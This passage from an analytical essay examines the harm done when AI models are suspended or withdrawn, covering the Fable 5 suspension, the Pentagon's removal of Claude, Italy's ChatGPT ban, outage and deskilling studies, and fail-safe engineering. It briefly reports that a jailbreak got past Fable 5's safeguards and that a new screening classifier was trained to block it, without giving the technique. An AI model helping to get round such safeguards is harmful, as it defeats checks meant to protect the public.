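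Anyone starting a new chat got an older model and could keep working, but programs written to call Fable 5 by name stopped until somebody changed them. This arrangement is worse for operators who depend on AI, because they mostly use it through programs. The triage software in the hypothetical hospital would have made API calls that nobody at the hospital could have edited.

News of the suspension also took time to reach customers who used the models through other companies. Amazon told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Netlify, a web-hosting company, resells access to AI models through a gateway. About six and a half hours after Willison's script stopped working, Netlify posted a notice that Fable 5 requests were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway*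 (2026), a copy of Netlify's incident record. Netlify marked the incident as resolved two days later, more than two weeks before Fable 5 came back. IsDown labelled Amazon's incident "minor". Anyone relying on status pages alone would greatly underestimate the suspension.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could move to Opus 4.8 and keep the same account and billing. This was about as easy as a substitution can be. However, Greenberg Traurig warns that a business may still have to check customer commitments, data rules and validation procedures before sending its work to a different model. A bank that has tested one model for a regulated task cannot always assume that the test covers another.

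The substitute, Opus 4.8, may have come under strain. IsDown's log shows elevated errors on it at 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5, as one would expect if displaced users all moved there together. But the log gives no cause, and it lists errors on Anthropic's models on most days that week, including two on versions of Opus 4.8 on 8 June, so the timing may well be a coincidence.

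The substitute was also available partly because the government chose not to apply its concern to other models. Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The company offered this as proof that the jailbreak was harmless. A more anxious official could have seen it as a reason to order Opus 4.8 withdrawn too, and users would then have lost the new model and its replacement on the same night.

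### How much damage the suspension did

The strongest protests came from people who defend computer networks. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter opposing the restriction, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. According to SC Media, the letter went to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director on the Sunday after the order. The signatories argued that the abilities that help an attacker find a flaw also help a defender fix it, so cutting off access could slow defenders while attackers carried on with other tools. Peter Swire, a law professor quoted in Scientific American, argued that banks and infrastructure operators should use the strongest AI available to look for their own weaknesses.

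These are serious people and the harm they describe is plausible, but they were mostly making predictions. Stamos's main complaint to Axios was that the precedent would lead American companies to stop building models that can do defensive security research. None of the letter's supporters quoted in these reports points to an attack that succeeded because a defender had lost Fable 5. CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes another prediction, that the restriction "could have far reaching consequences" for European hospitals, energy providers and banks. The State of AI describes teams "looking at error messages" but doesn't name any of them.

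Forrester concludes, with good reason, that the suspension of Fable 5 was unlikely to have caused businesses substantial harm. By Anthropic's dates, the model had been publicly available for only three days. Many organisations were testing it internally, but most had not yet built it into their products and services to a meaningful extent, and consumers paid a high premium to use it. Forrester warns that the next suspension may come later in a model's life.

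Some companies had also held back from using Fable 5 because Anthropic required that it keep customers' prompts and the model's replies for 30 days to detect abuse, which conflicted with their rules about confidential data. The State of AI says that Microsoft had reportedly blocked its employees from using the model for this reason before the government stepped in. Anthropic's figure of hundreds of millions of people is the number who could open the model, and far fewer can have come to need it by the Friday.

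The partners using Mythos 5 may have lost more than anyone else, because they had it for a specific and demanding job. Even the first of them to regain access waited two weeks. This kind of harm is hard to detect because a flaw that nobody found in those two weeks leaves no trace until an attacker uses it.

Anthropic maintains that the order had almost no benefit. It reports that every model it tested, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration that had alarmed officials. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and also described them as prompts for defensive work. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it had brought in an outside expert to help assess Amazon's concerns during the dispute. But it also reports that testers from the US Commerce Department's own AI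 centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the order did little to reduce danger, though it also did little damage.

Officials could not have known this on the Friday. They had a demonstration that the safeguards could fail and no agreed scale for judging how bad a jailbreak is, and use of the model was spreading quickly. Given what they knew, there was a case for acting on the third day, because the same order in the third month would have harmed users much more.

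### What came back

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic had trained it to block the technique Amazon had reported, and it does so in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and the request goes to Opus 4.8. But harmless requests now get flagged more often during routine coding and debugging.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers complained within days that the model now refused basic questions in the biological sciences and restricted coding tasks more than before. Paying subscribers could temporarily use only part of their weekly allowance on it. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got access later than Anthropic's direct users.

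Anthropic also accepted conditions. The Commerce Secretary's letter, quoted by 9to5Mac, ended the export licence requirement after the company agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

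The end of a suspension therefore disrupts dependent operators a second time. A firm that had built something on the 9 June version, moved it to Opus 4.8 on 12 June and wanted to move it back on 1 July would have had to test it three times, the last time on a model that sometimes passed requests to Opus 4.8.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US military had much more to lose when the government ordered it to stop using Claude earlier in the year. The order came out of a contract dispute in which Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Department of Defense insisted on the right to use them for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced several punishments. On 5 March the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

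*Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, Associated Press, 2026) quotes the department as saying the designation was "effective immediately". But Trump had given the military six months to phase out Claude, because it was already widely embedded in national security systems. That put the deadline around the end of August.

Installing another model was the easy part. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosts Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it is simple to swap models. The article goes on to describe what had to be rebuilt around the new one:

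- Engineers had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software that used it, one at a time.
- Any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could touch a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.
- Staff had to learn how the new model fails. People who had used Claude for months knew which prompts it handled badly and which answers to check twice.

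Kahn was particularly worried about that last item. People tend to trust automated systems too much, and in the early weeks they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. The Fable 5 suspension could hardly have caused this kind of harm, since nobody develops such habits in three days. A longer wind-down period does not entirely prevent it, because staff have to work with the new model to learn its faults.

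The same knowledge gave users a reason to resist switching. Those with the most customised ways of working with Claude had the most to lose, and the department needed their cooperation most.

Official estimates support the view that replacement would be slow. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products being used in US military operations in Iran. The government had declared the company's products a risk to its armed forces, but it kept using them in a war because it could not quickly do without them.

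Officials may have decided that stopping immediately was more dangerous than using Claude for a few more months. Or they may never have thought the model itself was hazardous, and used the designation to put pressure on Anthropic. The second explanation has some support, since American law defines a supply chain risk in terms of an adversary who might sabotage a system, and several former defence officials objected that the label did not fit. Either way, the department could wait, because nobody claimed that Claude would do something catastrophic before August, whereas officials did fear catastrophic behaviour from Fable 5.

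Some military users were less exposed than others. Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter aircraft and missiles, said it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models. The claim is believable, although companies have reason to play down their problems in public statements. Lockheed apparently had other models it could use, unlike users of the Pentagon's classified networks, where Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running until shortly before the dispute.

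An emergency is a bad time to negotiate for a substitute, even when one exists. Within hours of the February announcement, OpenAI announced a deal with the department for classified systems. It later had to amend the agreement to strengthen protections against surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it should not have rushed.

Anthropic challenged the government in court, arguing that it had exceeded its authority and violated due process. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against the company, but in April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. So civilian agencies could keep using Claude for the time being, but the Pentagon could exclude it. In mid-June, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5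 following US government order* reported that the blacklisting was still due to take effect later in the year.

This uncertainty also burdened operators that depended on Claude. Units that had begun to replace it in March did not know whether they would have to finish, while units that waited for the courts were using up their six months. Meanwhile, parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June as select government organisations, although Anthropic's notice calls them only US organisations.

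### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The Italian case is much older, but it is the only one of the three where economists have measured what happened to people's work. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI over ChatGPT, which was then four months old. The authority objected to the mass collection of personal data for training, a leak of some users' information, and the lack of any check on users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked people in Italy from using ChatGPT. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

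Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used Italy's ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment. They collected hourly records of the work of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Some were in Italy, and the rest were in European countries where ChatGPT was still available. They compared how output changed in Italy with how it changed elsewhere over the same days. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as a slow week before a holiday. It relies on the assumption that, without the ban, Italian output would have followed the same trend as output elsewhere.

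They found that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban, and then recovered.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at how Italians responded to the ban. Using daily data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, they compared Italy with a weighted average of countries that had resembled it before the ban. Interest in tools for bypassing the block rose significantly higher in Italy than in the comparison. They concluded that people quickly found ways to evade the restriction, and that the time spent doing so disrupted their work.

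A fall of half is very large for a product that was four months old, and there are reasons to doubt it. Two days is a short period, and programmers' output on GitHub varies a lot from day to day. The same economists later published a larger study of the ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used daily records from more than 36,000 users and also measured code quality. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. The evidence better supports a short disruption to some people's work than a halving of Italian programmers' output.

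The recovery also has two possible explanations. Developers may have gone back to working as they had a few months earlier, which would be encouraging for anyone planning a shutdown. Or they may have regained access to ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which makes a computer in Milan appear to be in Zurich. In that case, they recovered because the ban had stopped working. The evidence on evasion suggests that this explains at least some of the recovery.

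That workaround was possible because OpenAI had blocked the model in one country and left it running everywhere else. It would not have helped users of Fable 5, which Anthropic had switched off worldwide. A block that users can evade does less harm to people who depend on the system, but it is also less effective against a dangerous model, because the people most determined to misuse the model can evade the block too.

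### Why no case tests the worst combination

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Slight for most users, after three days | Deep in some units, including in a war | Moderate at most, after four months |
| Speed | Under five hours from the order | Up to six months | About a day |
| Substitute | Older Claude models, at once | Other companies' models, after security approval and retraining | ChatGPT itself, through tools that hid the user's location |
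| Number affected at once | All customers worldwide | Military users, in stages | Everyone in one country |

The two sudden withdrawals involved AI that few organisations had built anything important on. By contrast, the government allowed six months for the withdrawal of Claude because it was so deeply embedded. The cases therefore cannot be combined to estimate what would happen if a provider suddenly withdrew a model that thousands of organisations had used for years. The Fable 5 suspension had mild effects largely because of its timing, and the Pentagon's gradual withdrawal avoided the sudden loss that would have shown how much it depended on Claude.

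None of the three removed an AI that was running physical equipment, either. Even in the military, according to Kahn, Claude worked more like a chatbot added to existing software. It summarised information and was not connected to weapons or anything else that could act in the physical world. If it had been withdrawn overnight, analysts would have read the documents themselves and fallen behind.

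People can often repair the harm of falling behind. A developer in Turin who lost two days in April 2023 could make them up the following week. But if software that balances an electricity grid stops sending instructions, supply can stop matching demand within seconds, and extra work the following week can't replace the power a hospital needed that night.

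## Can people carry on when the AI stops?

Many plans for shutting down an AI system rely on people to take over its work and assume that enough of them still know how to do it. Economists have used accidental outages of AI services to measure how people manage without AI.

### Outages as natural experiments

The timing of an accidental outage has little to do with what users were doing, so researchers can compare an activity during the outage with the same activity at normal times and attribute much of the difference to the loss of the AI.

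Most of this research concerns share trading, because stock exchanges record every transaction. Lin Pengkai, Cheng Qiang and Zhao Yue of Singapore Management University identified eight major ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the university's research office, the outages lasted between 18 minutes and four hours, and trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average. Volume fell only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. It fell more for companies that had released news that day, and professional investors cut back more than retail investors did.

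In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He studied only retail investors, using five-minute intervals. Their trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3% during ChatGPT outages. The effect remained when the analysis left out days with company news or major economic announcements. Trading quality may suffer too, since *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that share prices took longer to absorb new information during outages.

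These effects are modest, as about nine-tenths of trading went on without ChatGPT. But an investor can often delay a trade by two hours, while a nurse with a full waiting room can't put off work that long. The first study also dates from 2023, when people had used ChatGPT for less than a year.

The evidence on programmers is thinner, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found mixed effects after Italy banned ChatGPT. When Claude failed on 24 February 2026, users filed more than 4,700 error reports. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reports a startup founder's claim, not based on any measurement, that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%.

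A failed experiment may be more informative. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began a study of how AI tools affect developers' speed. METR (2026) reports that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and that this made the results unreliable. Their refusal does not show that they were unable to work without AI, and in METR's previous study experienced developers took about 20% longer with it. Still, the people who rely most on AI are probably the most likely to avoid being tested without it, so the available studies may underestimate how badly they would cope.

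The most encouraging results come from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who received an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. It raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average. When the assistant failed for minutes or hours, the agents still finished chats faster than they had before they started using it. This advantage grew with months of use and appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely, so these agents had apparently learned from the suggestions. The estimates are imprecise because outages were rare.

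These agents were also well placed to carry on without the assistant. They wrote their own replies and ignored most of its suggestions, and on a normal day it made no suggestions in 30 to 40% of chats. This gave them daily practice at working without AI, which staff don't get when software does the whole task.

Before people can take over, they also have to notice that the AI has failed. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that people, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Generative AI incidents also took about 70% longer to bring under control. In roughly half of them, the service kept running but became slower or less reliable, and in about one in seven it gave invalid answers. A deliberate shutdown is easier to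 notice, as long as the software between the AI and its users displays the error instead of leaving old results on the screen.

### Evidence on skill loss

Most people in the outage studies had done the same work without AI a year or two earlier. After a decade, many of their successors will not have done it without AI. *Deskilling* means losing an ability through lack of use, and the best-known evidence that AI causes it comes from colonoscopy.

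In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the video and marks suspicious spots on the screen. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this software at the end of 2021. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection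 rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result was a surprise and that over-reliance on AI might partly explain it (Rogelberg, 2025).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, and both doctors and patients can change over six months. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking,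 which can strongly affect what they find.

Another of the study's results gives this explanation some support. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. But a change in the patients would also have lowered the second period's rates, both with and without the AI. And doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods.

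If the doctors did get worse, slipping attention is a more plausible cause than lost skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, the second period lasted about three months, and they did nearly half of their examinations in that period without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less motivated and less focused. The difference matters to anyone planning a shutdown, because attention might recover within days but a lost skill takes retraining.

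*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested the same question. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then after it was taken away altogether. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

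| Examinations that found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly differently after using the AI than before. The trial is better evidence than the Polish study because the researchers planned it in advance and followed each doctor through all three stages. But the AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they had little reason to rely on it, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. On present evidence, a few months of AI assistance probably does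 little lasting damage to a trained doctor's skills, but nobody has measured the effect of ten years of it.

People who learn a job with AI may be at greater risk than those who learned it without AI, since they may never acquire the skill. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, studied 113 students in two programming courses at a Dutch university in 2023. They estimated each student's use of ChatGPT from how closely the student's homework resembled ChatGPT's answers. Weaker students might use ChatGPT more, so the researchers also used ChatGPT outages, which changed its availability for reasons unrelated to the students. They found that using ChatGPT to produce answers reduced what students learned over the course.

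The same researchers found no overall effect in two laboratory experiments. Students who asked for explanations understood each topic better, while those who asked for solutions understood it less well. A hospital could apply this by having trainees make their own assessment before they see the AI's.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why a human fallback tends to be weakest when it is most needed. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* concerned chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails.

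People have trouble monitoring an automated system and taking over when it stops. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Manual skills fade without use, and so does the ability to quickly recall what to do. An operator who has only been monitoring also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that workers in some plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency handover doesn't allow time for that.

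The situation is also likely to be abnormal, since the automation would otherwise still be running. The operator therefore needs more skill than someone who runs the process by hand every day, but has had less practice. Bainbridge warned that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. She also argued that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never intervene.

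*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) applies this literature to generative AI tools and attributes some of programmers' difficulties with them to the same causes. The literature applies less closely to a deliberate shutdown. A government that withdraws a model because it could help people build weapons may do so when nothing unusual is happening in the hospitals that use it. Staff would then need only routine skill. They would need the extra skill Bainbridge describes if the emergency that prompted the shutdown also strained the hospital, for instance if a cyberattack disabled other equipment as well.

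### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals apparently blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot could not fly safely without a reliable airspeed reading, so it disconnected, as designed. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were in control.

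The aircraft could still fly, but the co-pilot at the controls pulled its nose up. It climbed and slowed until it *stalled*, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. The crew never recognised the stall, even after the captain returned. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

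In its 2012 final report, France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, attributed the crash to a chain of events that began with the blocked tubes. One pilot's control inputs then destabilised the aircraft, neither pilot connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and the crew did not recognise the stall or try to recover from it.

The investigators did not treat the autopilot's disconnection as a malfunction, and the engines had responded to the crew throughout. They blamed the crash on more than the pilots' own failings. Neither co-pilot had received training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed there. The investigators also described how surprise disrupted the crew's teamwork, and criticised the way the cockpit presented the problem. The stall warning, for example, stopped when the measured speed became extremely low and sounded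 again when it rose, so lowering the nose, which was the right response, could set off the alarm. The BEA recommended regular practice in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude.

Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely, so a sudden handover does not usually end in disaster. Flight 447 crashed because several problems combined. The pilots had no warning, the information they received was confusing, they had not practised the task, and they had only minutes to work out what was happening. Someone who shuts down an AI model can prevent some of these problems. Even half an hour's notice would give control room staff time to find out what the software had been doing.

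### When nobody can take over

When an AI that sorts patients in an emergency department stops, a person can do the sorting instead. People who use AI for companionship may have no such fallback, because nobody else can be the particular character that a user has talked to every night for two years.

In February 2023 the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. The app kept running, but many users felt their companion had become somebody else. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), using users' posts and experiments. Users who felt the companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and value the new version less. In another survey, users said they felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. In March 2023 the company restored the feature for people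 who had joined before the change.

OpenAI caused a similar reaction in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older and warmer model, from ChatGPT. It brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, but ChatGPT has so many users that this is still a large number of people. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep the model. Some users had built their work around it, and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai concluded that losing the choice turned private complaints into an organised protest.

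Posts on Reddit and X come mostly from people who feel strongly, so neither study can establish how many users were badly hurt or for how long. The users' grief appears to be real, but it does not prove that the service was good for them. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. Users' attachment to a companion may be the reason to withdraw it, and the most attached users may be in danger from both the service and its removal.

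Character.AI, another companion service, has tried a gradual withdrawal. In October 2025, facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within four weeks. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit as the date approached. This gave parents and counsellors time to prepare, but it also let children spend another month using a service that the company considered unsuitable for them.

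When Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, adults faced losing their companions too, but so far they have kept them. The company said in December that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. Users' data, including years of intimate conversations, will go to the buyer, apart from the accounts and data of under-18s. TechSpot had reported in November that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. The companions survive because somebody was willing to pay for the platform. A shutdown order would leave nothing to sell, and users who wanted a record of their conversations would need the chance to download it first.

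### Drills and their staffing cost

Some people who work on AI safety propose requiring operators of hazardous or essential services to show, in an exercise, that they can run for 72 hours without AI while keeping errors within agreed limits. The original version of Montana's bill was a step in this direction because it included an annual test of the fallback plan.

Under the proposal, an operator would decide beforehand which events require staff to turn the AI off, and name someone on each shift who can do so without asking permission. The operator would also set a deadline for regaining control. A chemical plant, for example, might require its staff to have a unit stable under manual control within 30 minutes, then time them in drills. The operator would record mistakes made without the AI and the share of staff who had taken part in the drills. After a real shutdown, the AI would at first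 only give advice, while people ran the process and compared its suggestions with their own decisions.

A drill would expose problems that are hard to see in a written plan, such as a night shift that no longer has a paper list. It is less able to reproduce surprise, since staff usually know that a drill is coming and that it will end. It can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent if a hospital turns off useful software while treating real patients. The hospital can avoid that by using simulators or by running the old procedure alongside the AI for a few hours. Participation should be compulsory, because METR's experience suggests that the people most dependent on AI would otherwise stay away.

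Practicing work without AI need not reduce output much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured a 15% gain in output from AI in customer support. If agents return to their old speed without AI, and each works one day in 20 without it, the employer would lose about 0.7% of its output. If AI had doubled each agent's output, the loss would be 2.5%.

Keeping enough people is much more expensive. An employer that used the 15% gain to reduce its staff would have 13% fewer agents, and in a shutdown the remaining agents could handle only 87% of the work, however well they had practised. If AI had doubled output and the employer had halved its staff, half of the work would go undone. In a hospital or control room that never closes, filling one extra post takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sickness.

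Operators can reduce the cost of keeping backup staff by postponing less urgent work, sharing a reserve of trained staff with their neighbours, or keeping an automated fallback for part of the load. But operators often buy AI to save on staff, and a rule that made them keep everyone needed for full manual service would cancel much of that saving. They will therefore press for a standard that covers only their most essential work.

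## When is stopping the safe thing for a machine to do?

If people cannot take over an AI's work quickly enough, the harm from a shutdown depends on how the machine itself stops. In engineering terms, a stop is safe only if it passes three tests:

- A low-harm state exists.
- The machine can reach that state in time.
- The state stays low-harm for as long as the machine remains in it.

| Machine | Does a low-harm state exist? | Can the machine reach it in time? | Does it stay low-harm? |
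|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Yes, standing with the brakes on | Yes, if the signals leave enough clear track ahead | Usually, but not in a burning tunnel |
| Airliner in flight | Yes, parked on the ground | Often not | Yes, once it has landed |
| Ventilator | Only if something else helps the patient breathe | Only if help arrives within minutes | Only while the help continues |
| Chatbot | Yes, for most users | Yes, almost at once | It depends what people were using it for |

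Trains are a classic example of fail-safe design. Air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train keeps the brakes off, so if a carriage comes loose and the pipe breaks, the pressure drops and the brakes come on. But a stop that is safe in open country can kill people in a tunnel that is filling with smoke. German trains on lines with long tunnels therefore have a control that lets the driver override a passenger's emergency brake and continue to the exit.

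An airliner often fails the second test, because over an ocean it may be three hours from the nearest runway.

A ventilator pumps air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. If it stops, the patient's brain can suffer permanent damage within minutes. Many ventilators respond to an internal fault by sounding an alarm and opening a valve to the air in the room, which helps only patients who can still draw a breath. Other patients need a nurse to pump air into their lungs with a hand-squeezed bag, so a ventilator can stop safely only when a trained person is beside it.

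A chatbot is harder to classify. If someone is using it to draft a birthday speech, it can stop within a second and stay off for a month without hurting anyone. But the same model may also run the patient-sorting software in the invented hospital. Stopping it there passes the first test only if staff can sort patients by hand, and the third only for as long as they can continue doing so. A train's designers can choose one safe state for it, but a language model needs a different one for each use. The EU AI Act's phrase "halt in a safe state" is therefore easier to apply to a finished product than to the model inside it.

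### How long a machine has to stop

The second test has an exact form in ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars. The *fault-tolerant time interval* is the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a dangerous event if no safety mechanism acted. A fail-safe design has to satisfy this condition:

time to detect the fault + time to reach a safe state < fault-tolerant time interval

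Suppose the motor that assists a car's steering starts turning the wheel by itself, and engineers calculate that the car could swerve dangerously after 100 milliseconds. If a monitoring circuit takes 40 milliseconds to detect the fault and another 30 to disconnect the motor, the design has 30 milliseconds to spare. Once the motor is disconnected, the driver has to steer without assistance, which is tiring but fairly safe.

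When a system cannot reach a safe state within the interval, ISO 26262 allows *emergency operation*. The system keeps running for a limited time, usually with fewer functions or less backup, until it can stop safely.

The same calculation applies to the hospital. If staff take 20 minutes to notice that the patient list has stopped updating and 15 more to start sorting patients by hand, the gap lasts 35 minutes. The shutdown is safe only if no waiting patient could come to serious harm in that time, which an emergency department can't guarantee. The provider can't control how fast a patient deteriorates, but it can eliminate the 20-minute delay in noticing by warning staff before the shutdown.

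### What it costs to keep going

A machine that cannot stop safely needs a fail-operational design, which is expensive. The usual method is *redundancy*, building several channels that can each do the job. A channel is a complete path from a sensor through a computer to a motor or valve. If two channels disagree, the system can detect a fault but can't tell which channel is wrong. With three, it can follow the majority. Each channel also needs its own power supply, or one blown fuse could disable them all.

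Suppose each of two channels fails once in 10,000 hours on average. If their failures are independent, both will fail within the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if one failure in a hundred disables both channels, for example because of a mistake in software they share, the system will fail about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often.

To avoid such shared mistakes, designers make the channels *diverse*, with different parts and software. The Boeing 777, for example, has three primary flight computers, each containing three processors of different types. All this equipment adds weight and needs maintenance, and nine processors need repairs more often than one would.

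Using independently written programs to guard against failure also works less well than one might hope. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification, then ran a million tests on each version. Different programmers had made similar mistakes on the hard parts of the problem, so their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

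IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, describes both stopping a machine by cutting its power at once and a controlled stop, in which the machine keeps its power until its moving parts have come to rest. An immediate cut is better if somebody is touching a live wire, but a controlled stop is better for a heavy spinning drum, which might coast for minutes without power but can brake in seconds with it. An emergency stop button may work either way, depending on which is safer for that machine. An AI agent that is halfway through moving patient records between two databases is more like the drum, because a sudden halt could leave some records in neither.

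### The minimal risk condition

Among AI systems, driverless cars have the most extensive record of stopping. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons a car may need to stop, including sudden ice, a lost radio connection and a passenger who interferes with the driving.

The car should then reach a state called a *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The manoeuvre that gets the car there is called a *minimal risk manoeuvre*.

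The risk in a minimal risk condition may still be high, despite the name. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the risk does not have to be objectively minimal and that SAE J3016 does not claim to be a safety standard. Kröger and Brettin describe the condition as the least risky state available at that moment, which is not necessarily a safe one. For example, a car that has lost its engine in the middle lane of a motorway may have no better option than to stop there. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a car that simply stops, without analysing its surroundings, has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end up in a good place.

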